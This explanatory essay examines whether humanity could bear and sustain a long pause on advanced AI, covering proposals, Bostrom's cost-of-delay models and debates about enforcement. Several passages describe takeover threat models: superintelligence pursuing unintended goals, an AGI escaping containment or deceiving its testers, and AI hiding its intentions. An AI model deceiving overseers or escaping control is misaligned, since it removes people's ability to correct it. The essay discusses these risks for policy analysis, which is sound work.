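# Whether Humanity Could Survive and Sustain a Long Pause on Advanced AI

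## What a pause would be, and the argument that humanity would accept one

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and public figures have repeatedly asked governments to stop companies from building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) until someone can show that it is safe. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at virtually every mental task. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading companies are trying to. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition, and tens of thousands of people signed it. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) described a possible treaty to impose one, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence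 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and they accept that the halt might need to last decades.

Holding back a profitable technology for a long time would be a burden, but supporters of a halt argue that humanity has borne heavier ones when it believed its survival was at stake, most obviously in the Second World War. Their argument depends on claims about economics and human behaviour, which one can examine without first settling how dangerous AI is.

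### Pauses, slowdowns and bans

A *pause*, or halt, is an enforced stop on making AI systems more capable. People could keep using existing systems, such as today's chatbots and coding agents, but companies could not train better ones. A *slowdown* limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. A *permanent ban* is a pause that nobody intends to lift.

Campaigners do not always use the words this way. The campaign group PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. Read literally, this would let companies keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence. In practice, the ban would be close to a broader pause, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues want progress to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For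 Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make matters better or worse.

Whether a policy is a pause or a slowdown also depends on its method. Many proposals rely on a *compute ceiling*, a legal limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling alone would not stop AI from improving, even if governments set it below the scale that companies commonly use. Training data and training methods would still get better. Improvement in methods, called *algorithmic progress*, lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. A compute ceiling by itself is therefore a slowdown. To turn it into a pause, Scher and colleagues add legal restrictions on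 research into better algorithms.

The *exit condition* is whatever would end a pause, such as a proven method of making superintelligence safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), calls for "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and for strong public support. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing a limit from conditions for ending an agreement. For example, governments could raise a compute ceiling in steps while keeping the treaty.

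Earlier treaties give little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to devise their own way to end it, and every option has a drawback. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while the danger remains, and companies could spend the last years preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. Signatories could instead list technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and resume development once someone had solved them, but this works only if they pick the right problems. Finke recommends starting with a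 fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming, and allowing states to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Some supporters see no need to settle any of this beforehand. *What happens after we stop AI*, an online essay, compares the situation to a house fire, which the owner puts out before deciding whether to go on living there. That may be sound advice about whether to stop, but it does not help predict whether the stop would hold, because how long it must hold depends on what would end it.

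### Why researchers disagree about the danger

The case for alarm begins with how engineers make modern AI. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and run an automatic process that adjusts them until the system does well at its training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers and predict what the system will do in a new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, describe such systems as "grown, not crafted" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

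Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lays out the rest of their reasoning. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals, which need not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people. It could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and devise strategies that no human can foresee. Its makers would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because tests on systems too weak to kill anyone might reveal little about a system that can. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, add that progress is unlikely to stop at the human level. They note that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning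 a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

Kraus finds this argument vivid but incomplete. Evolution had no engineer who could halt the process, run tests and make changes, whereas AI developers do all of these things. They may also be able to use each generation of systems to make the next one safer. Kraus sees no firm reason to expect the sharp break that Yudkowsky and Soares predict between systems that are safe to study and systems that are not. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee power, since tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would create real obstacles for a hostile system. In a blog post on a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly suspects that their story of rapid conquest overlooks practical bottlenecks, but he still concludes that governments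 should be far more cautious.

Estimates of the risk vary accordingly. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, gives a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade. Wennerberg also reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will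 have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. These are personal judgements, and nobody can measure the true number. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg also quotes, rejects the discussion as a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms.

### Three senses of "survivable"

People who ask whether humanity could survive a pause may have quite different worries in mind.

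Some people who ask whether humanity could survive a pause mean whether people and economies could withstand the losses. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead in AI, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Sick people might also wait longer for cures that better AI could have found. Opinions on how much harm a pause would do differ widely. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies would "tank the global economy".

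Others worry that a pause would create a greater danger than it removes. Chips could pile up while it lasted. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, developers might suddenly put all that hardware to use once governments lifted the limit, and capabilities could jump almost overnight. A society that foresaw this might keep extending the pause until it became effectively permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that this would be the real catastrophe, because never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The post also argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be very hard to restart. Enforcement also carries dangers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they believe it opens fewer than the present course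 does.

The remaining test is endurance, or whether the commitment would hold until the world met the exit condition. A pause could pass the other two tests and fail this one. People might live comfortably under it for fifteen years, until one large country abandoned it. A pause could also endure while doing great harm, if a government had enough force to sustain it.

### The argument in four premises

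The case that humanity would accept and keep up a long pause comes down to four claims.

1. The costs of a pause are bearable.
2. Societies accept heavy costs when they judge their survival to be at stake.
3. Societies can come to judge AI in that way.
4. The commitment can last long enough for the world to reach the exit condition.

The premises depend on one another. If a pause requires little sacrifice, people would need far less than wartime resolve to accept it. If it must last for generations, even a modest yearly sacrifice may wear them down.

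Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Estimates of the money and lives that would be lost by waiting test whether the burden is bearable (premise 1), and some also test whether a pause would do more harm than good. The Second World War shows how much societies have given up for survival (premise 2) and what the sacrifice did to them (premise 1). Laboratory games in which players must pay to avert a shared loss also bear on premise 2, though with far smaller stakes. Evidence on whether AI could come to count as a threat to survival (premise 3) comes from political theory, the history of alarms that failed, and the way companies, governments and the public have treated the warnings of 2026. Surveys bear on premises 1 and 3 because they record what people say they would give up and what they fear. Evidence on whether a pause could last (premise 4) comes from technical estimates of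 how long governments could enforce one, the histories of earlier moratoriums on dangerous technologies, and the experience of COVID-19. The pandemic is a test of *compliance fatigue*, a decline over time in people's willingness to follow burdensome rules while the threat remains.

### The case that Yudkowsky and Soares make

Chapter 13 of the book, *Shut It Down*, calls for a global ban on advanced AI development, which the book's website says should last "for a long period of time". Chapter 14 argues that humanity could still bring this about. According to Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, the authors find hope in the expensive and painful things humanity has done before, such as winning the Second World War and avoiding a nuclear one. Their answers to objections on the website fill in much of the argument.

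*Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that most people would notice very little during a pause. Chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, though ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often", and society could spend years working out how to use the AI it already has. The authors would make exceptions for medical AI, under supervision. Better ways to verify what AI chips are doing would let governments safely permit more uses. The authors think that the United States restricts medicines, housing and nuclear power far too tightly, but they take those restrictions as proof that a society can hold a technology back when it wants to.

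*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* responds to the objection that a delay would let people die whom superintelligence could have saved. It argues that a superintelligence built in haste would kill those patients too, and that medical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI tools. It also rejects the idea that the choice is between superintelligence now and never. It supports a delay, and says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds.

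*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers, "Not if they understand the threat." It argues that a leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone, including the leader's own children, would have no motive to cheat and every motive to help enforce the ban. It notes that North Korea defied the world to get nuclear weapons but has never fired them at an enemy. If a state pressed on regardless, it accepts military force against that state, and even war, as a last resort.

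Whether a leader would accept a pause depends heavily on how grave they think the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might well gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Their prediction that states would cooperate therefore assumes that leaders will come to see superintelligence as close to certain suicide. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and observe that governments already guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. But they are arguing about what governments ought to do, and a 10% risk is much closer to the gamble that Yudkowsky and Soares think some leader might take than to the near certainty their prediction assumes. Other critics doubt that understanding the danger would be enough, because each state might prefer a mutual halt to a race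 and still have a reason to defect from the halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the threat, but they see signs of progress. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* they report that various officials in Washington share their concern but cannot act unless many others in the United States and abroad join them. A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book in Congress.

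The book also contains evidence that humanity might not change course. Chapter 12 describes people who ignored or played down catastrophes, including Chernobyl and the Titanic. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, think this part of the book is right. They say that money, glory, a general bias towards optimism and the difficulty of picturing an unprecedented threat lead people in the AI industry to discount the danger. For that reason, they are less hopeful that humanity will change course than the authors are in chapter 14. Kraus notes that the authors themselves write in their online material that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", but considers this claim too sweeping to accept without a book-length argument for it.

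The authors think a ban could last a long time, and they take encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the invention of the atomic bomb, only a limited number of countries have it and there has been no large nuclear war. Another eighty years before superintelligence, they write, "might well be enough". *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that a ban could not be permanent, predicting that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that some rogue actor would get around the controls. The authors don't want a permanent ban either, partly because they suspect it would take draconian control over what people think and do.

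They would prefer to use the pause to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, and to end it once researchers were clever enough to make superintelligence safe on the first try. How long the pause must last therefore depends on progress in biotechnology. They speak of decades but give no firmer date.

### MIRI's comparison with wartime alliances

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses the defensive military coalition, which states form to defeat an urgent outside threat, as its model for why rival states might join a halt and stay in it. It gives seven historical examples in which rivals or open enemies ended up fighting the same opponent. MIRI finds the more common comparison to nuclear nonproliferation treaties misleading, because those treaties keep an existing weapon from spreading, while the proposed halt would prevent anyone, including superpowers, from creating the dangerous technology.

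| Coalition | Rivals who fought the same enemy | Common enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | Persia |
| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Venice and Spain | Ottoman Empire |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Britain and France | Russia |
| Allies in the First World War, 1914–1918 | Russia and Japan | Central Powers |
| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Japan |
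| Allies in the Second World War, 1939–1945 | Western powers and the Soviet Union | Axis powers |
| Campaign against Islamic State, 2014–2019 | United States and Iran; Turkey and Kurdish forces | Islamic State |

The Chinese case matters most to MIRI's argument because the Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. In MIRI's view, if superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, the United States and China ought to work together against it in the same way.

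Wartime coalitions also show how much states are willing to spend. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, according to the essay. MIRI expects a halt to cost much less and calls even that an understatement, but gives no estimate. A government at war loses lives and spends money it already has, whereas a halt would mostly mean going without growth that unrestricted AI might have brought. MIRI acknowledges that this effect on growth could be real.

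The essay does not assume that everyone would be persuaded. In the future MIRI finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some governments and companies remain hostile, a few of them drawn by the prospect of unlimited wealth and power. Threats would not deter these actors, so the coalition would have to make it physically impossible for them to build superintelligence by unsafe methods, which is what MIRI means by defeating the threat.

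MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect. A critic could fairly object that the threat from AI is unclear, is not external, or cannot be defeated. MIRI hopes that the danger will become clearer with time, and soon enough for governments to act. It grants that superintelligence is nothing like a hostile state, but suggests that people could learn to think of a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a foreign power. That would take an effort of imagination that the Greek cities did not need in 480 BC, when the Persian army was already on its way.

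MIRI also accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. It sees an advantage in this, since wartime allies tend to plan for what comes next. Delegates met at Bretton Woods to design a postwar financial system while the Second World War was still going on, and MIRI wants members of an AI coalition to use the halt to solve the problems that would let it end. But a halt that worked would keep superintelligence from ever appearing, so its members would have to stay together against a danger none of them had seen. MIRI writes that the halt could need to last for decades, but by MIRI's own dates the longest-lived alliance on its list, the Second United Front, lasted ten years, and the essay calls it brief.

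## Calculations of what waiting would cost

Whether people could bear a pause depends first on what they would lose by waiting, and the largest loss may be lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculated how long people alive today should wait before launching such a system if all they want is long and good lives. In his models, the best wait is often a few years or less, even when the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is high.

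Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery, but the disease will be fatal without it. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, though each day carries a small risk. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom prefers his comparison because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

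Bostrom's calculation uses a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist now. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. He does not present this view as the whole of ethics, and he leaves the interests of future people to later work.

### Launching now or never

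The simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of catastrophe *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which beats 40 years whenever

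*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

In general, launching lengthens the average life if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − (life expectancy without superintelligence / life expectancy with it). The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

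### How long to wait

A pause adds a third choice of launching later, when safety research has made success more likely. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. If the launch is delayed by another year, those people lose their chance of a long life, while everyone else faces a safer launch. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile, roughly, only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.8% of the chance of success. If a launch today has a 90% chance of success, the year must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.72 percentage points. If the chance of success is only 50%, the threshold is 0.4 points.

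Bostrom's model has the same structure but is harder on delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 remaining years. It also gives the delay credit for the ordinary year of life that people enjoy while they wait, which lowers the threshold by about 0.07 points. When success is 50% likely, the chance of catastrophe must then fall by about 1.2 points a year to justify waiting. The best waiting time is

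*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, the model recommends launching at once.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and safety research cuts it by 5% of its remaining value each year. In the model, the best wait is then 8.8 years, after which launching would still carry a 32% chance of killing everyone. At this rate of progress, launching immediately is best if the starting risk is below 32%. A starting risk of 10%, the figure many experts give, would justify a delay only if safety research cut the risk by about a fifth each year.

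Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If a 50% risk halved every year, a wait of about four years would remove most of the danger. If it fell by only 1% a year, waiting would add so little safety that, in the model, launching at once would be best. Long waits make sense at rates of progress between these, and mainly when the starting risk is very high.

The best length of wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant 2.5% a year is about three times the current rate, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% instead lengthens the best wait in the example from about nine years to about 27. But 0.8% is too low for later years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait lies somewhere between the two.

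### Discounting, quality of life and the timing of a pause

Many people value distant benefits less than near ones, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Discounting makes centuries of extra life less valuable, so people have less reason to gamble for them. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatient people want it sooner. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formulas for the same example, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year.

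| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% yearly discount | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| 3% discount, later life ten times as good | About 5 months | 49% |

Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion, using estimates from health economics, the recommended waits become somewhat longer.

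Bostrom uses more detailed models to work out when a pause would do the most good. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. They can then test AGI itself and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months after AGI is built, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

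This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's plan, which would stop progress before AI can automate AI research. The disagreement is about whether people could safely contain and study a system that capable. If it could escape or deceive its testers, the period that Bostrom considers most useful for research would also be the most dangerous.

Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without AGI, because most people could then expect to live through the delay. People who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the recommended wait.

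### How a pause could go wrong

In all these models, a planner can simply choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that real pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Governments might exempt national security, which would push the work into secret military programmes. Countries that agreed to stop might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. Recession could make people more inclined to fight over what remained.

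He is least worried about a leading company that uses its head start to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban with effective inspections might avoid a military race, but it is more likely to become permanent because nobody could continue the work. Leaders who intend to launch might also keep postponing it.

### Objections to the calculation

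Bostrom notes that one could read the chance of catastrophe in the 97% threshold more generally, as the share of humanity expected to die at launch. On that reading, the simple rule gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. Almost anyone would find the plan monstrous, but the gamble may be worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive, while the plan leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

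One reply is that the rule only identifies the choice with the longer average life, and does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Another is that killing people differs from allowing a technology to develop, and that the plan would divide humanity into a few people who gain enormously and billions of victims. These are good reasons to find the plan especially repugnant, but they are not reasons to ignore the gamble's greater chance of extinction. Large chances of extinction are also still acceptable under the more elaborate models.

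In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He thinks its disclaimer about future people lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of what they want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. The paper never mentions consent, although he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

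Bostrom considers people's concern for others. An old person may favour delay for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may favour speed for a grandparent's, and he suspects that these roughly cancel out. But he counts only concern for people already alive, which leaves out Häggström's wish that humanity should have a future. The demand for consent also raises a question for supporters of a pause, since a long one would seriously harm the old and the sick. An important difference is that voters could end a pause they regretted but could not undo a fatal launch.

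Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. In the example above, launching at once gives people now alive an average of 700 more years, waiting nine years gives them 774, and waiting 21 years gives them about 703. Launching at once and waiting 21 years are therefore almost equally good for them, but the chance of extinction is 50% with an immediate launch and about 17% after a 21-year wait. Someone who cared mainly about their own generation, and only slightly about later ones, would have good reason to wait the 21 years.

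Giving future people full weight can justify far longer delays. In an essay two decades earlier, Bostrom argued that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point, as Matthew Barnett reports in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett (2023) doubts the assumptions behind that figure: that people alive today are replaceable, that twice as many settled galaxies would be twice as good, and that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be just as valuable by our standards as one built soon. Barnett finds the last assumption odd in people who fear that AI will have the wrong values, because human values could also drift a long way in a million years.

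Barnett's main practical objection is that as a pause gets longer, its benefits shrink and its harms grow. Researchers would do the most useful safety work first, but people would go on dying and missing out on the wealth that AI could have created. He also thinks the evidence for catastrophe is too weak to justify these losses. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, and Barnett himself expected that no company could prove within six months, and perhaps not within decades, that its AI was not hiding its intentions.

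The online essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be if it cut the chance by one point, because nearly a billion people who might have lived would die in the meantime. That number looks too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes, some of which no medicine could prevent. The lower figure still supports the essay's conclusion, because one percentage point of eight billion people is only 80 million. Counting only people alive today, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight points to offset the 620 million deaths.

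The essay argues that extinction caused by AI would differ from extinction caused by an asteroid, because AI that destroyed humanity could go on to build a civilisation of its own. It therefore treats AI chiefly as a danger to people alive today, to be weighed against what AI could do for them. This step is much more contentious than the arithmetic. It assumes that the AI's civilisation would contain something worthwhile, but nobody knows whether its members would be conscious, or whether their aims would have any value if they were.

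The essay also denies that a pause would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But engineers could learn from aeroplane crashes, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### Medicine, growth and financial markets

In Bostrom's basic models, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence arrives. The real decline would probably be slower, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people. Many patients might wait years for treatments that already existed. If cures came late or reached only the rich, some of the people who died during a pause would have died even without it.

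Yudkowsky and Soares hope that specialised AI tools could keep medical research moving while more dangerous systems remained banned. A commenter on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* doubts that such tools would be enough. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also required new industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. AI that could do many kinds of work would help build such industries, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would not. On this view, a pause would target the AI that would help medicine most.

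Economic losses are even harder to estimate. Barnett notes that in many economic models, AI able to replace human labour could make people several orders of magnitude richer. If so, a long pause would forgo more growth than any earlier policy. But money matters less to people who already have plenty. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Its choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The society tolerates much more risk if AI also lengthens lives, so medical progress is a stronger argument against delay than higher income.

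A pause would remove only the gains from better models, and businesses could still find new uses for the existing ones. Some opponents of a pause nonetheless think stopping AI now would be like stopping electricity in 1880, because AI may come to drive most other progress.

A credible pause would immediately lower the valuations of AI companies, chipmakers and data centres, before anyone lost a product they were using, because investors value these businesses partly on the expectation that future models will be far more capable. Most of that fall would reflect profits that investors no longer expected, and the chips and buildings would still exist. Damage to the wider economy would depend on how much companies had borrowed against those profits and how many other jobs depended on new construction. Governments could soften the shock by announcing limits in advance, although a long warning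 would give companies time to rush development before the limits took effect.

### Dangers that continue during a pause

Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and falling birth rates would remain threats during a pause. A superintelligence that worked as intended could help to prevent wars and counter new diseases, so going without it would mean giving up some safety too. Leopold Aschenbrenner set out a general form of this argument in a 2020 economic model, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell.

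In the model, new technology makes people richer but also creates new ways to destroy civilisation. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls. In Bostrom's summary, humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but still too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and so improve humanity's chances of long-run survival, even while raising the risk in the short run.

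Stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology. Suppose the world's current technology carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The chance of extinction would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If nothing ever changed, extinction would eventually become almost certain.

The model best fits dangers that build up over time. Much of the danger from superintelligence may come all at once, when someone first builds it. Building it sooner would not reduce that risk and would leave less time to prepare. A pause on AI also need not mean stagnation, because other industries could keep growing and societies could spend some of the added wealth on protection against pandemics or war.

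Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, discusses several estimates of how large these other dangers are. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from biology, including engineered pandemics, at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, gave a chance above 50% that without AI, within a hundred years, people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" through some mixture of bioweapons, stagnation, tyranny and collapsing birth rates.

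These numbers can be put into a version of Bostrom's model that he does not run, in which the aim is for humanity to survive both the wait and the launch. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 84 years using Ord's estimate. It is about 28 years using Alexander's 50%, if all of that is treated as extinction, which overstates his claim. Both waits are much longer than the nine years that is best under the same assumptions when only the lives of existing people count. Both also depend on safety research keeping up its pace for decades, but Bostrom expects it to slow down. Still, other existential dangers are a stronger reason against waiting many centuries than against waiting a few decades.

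The dangers also have different timescales. Alexander expected stagnation and falling birth rates to take a few generations to become critical, so a pause of 20 or 30 years would do little to worsen them. A pandemic or nuclear war could happen next year. Yet AI that fell short of superintelligence might raise both risks, by helping people design weapons or by making rival governments more afraid of each other. Heninger adds that someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology has little reason to speed up AI to prevent pandemics.

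### Police states and permanent stagnation

Barnett fears that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a wider plan to close all its nuclear plants.

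Barnett also thinks an indefinite pause would need extraordinary powers of enforcement. Any country that broke it might become richer than all the others combined. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although the reward for becoming one is much smaller. As the cost of training AI fell, more people could break the rules, and the police would have to watch small groups of researchers as well as large data centres. Preventing the development of better algorithms could mean stopping people from publishing ideas. He concludes that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. Habits formed under such a state might outlast the pause, much as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

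If the regime were stable enough, people might come to see a world without technological progress as natural and never lift the pause. Some other disaster could kill their descendants centuries later. Barnett does not think this particularly likely, but considers it awkward for people who care most about humanity's long-term future.

Heninger thinks people with these fears overlook how often technologies stall. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear power plant begun after that year would open in the United States until 2023. In 1973, the government had predicted that nuclear power would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. Its share settled at about 20% because regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants cost too much to build. The listener might have guessed that the cause was a war, an economic collapse or a world government. Economic growth was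 probably slower as a result of the stall, but it continued, and no police state appeared.

Supporters of regulation draw a similar lesson in Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate. They accept that regulators often block useful things, but say that regulators usually block dangerous ones too. They claim that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. However, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, although that accident did far less harm than Chernobyl.

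The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Americans could still get electricity from coal and gas, but there may be no substitute for what superintelligence could offer. A power station is also large, hard to hide and impossible to copy in minutes. Heninger acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely and that finished systems are easy to send abroad. But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and he expects algorithmic progress to slow sharply once money and talented people move to other industries. If he is right, the difficulty of enforcement would grow more slowly than Barnett fears.

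A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people and states would almost certainly choose to resume AI development rather than create a police state to preserve a pause. If so, tyranny would be less likely and a broken pause more likely. Barnett replies that totalitarian government is not a remote possibility, since Germany, the Soviet Union and China all experienced it in the last century.

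Heninger doubts that force could sustain a pause for very long, because an institution lasts for centuries only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and a police state will not survive once its own elite stops believing in it. His historical evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. He thinks it can inform a debate about a 100-year pause but is much less informative about a 1,000-year one.

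One reader of the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* thought even a peaceful 50-year ban might be a dystopia, because the reader and most of the people they love would die of old age before it ended.

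## Estimates of how long a halt could be enforced

A pause would have to last until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, and nobody knows how long that would take. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt of several decades, while *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a slowdown of about ten years. Both proposals depend on an agreement between the United States and China, but their supporters disagree about how long such an agreement could last and how people should use the extra time.

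### The draft treaty

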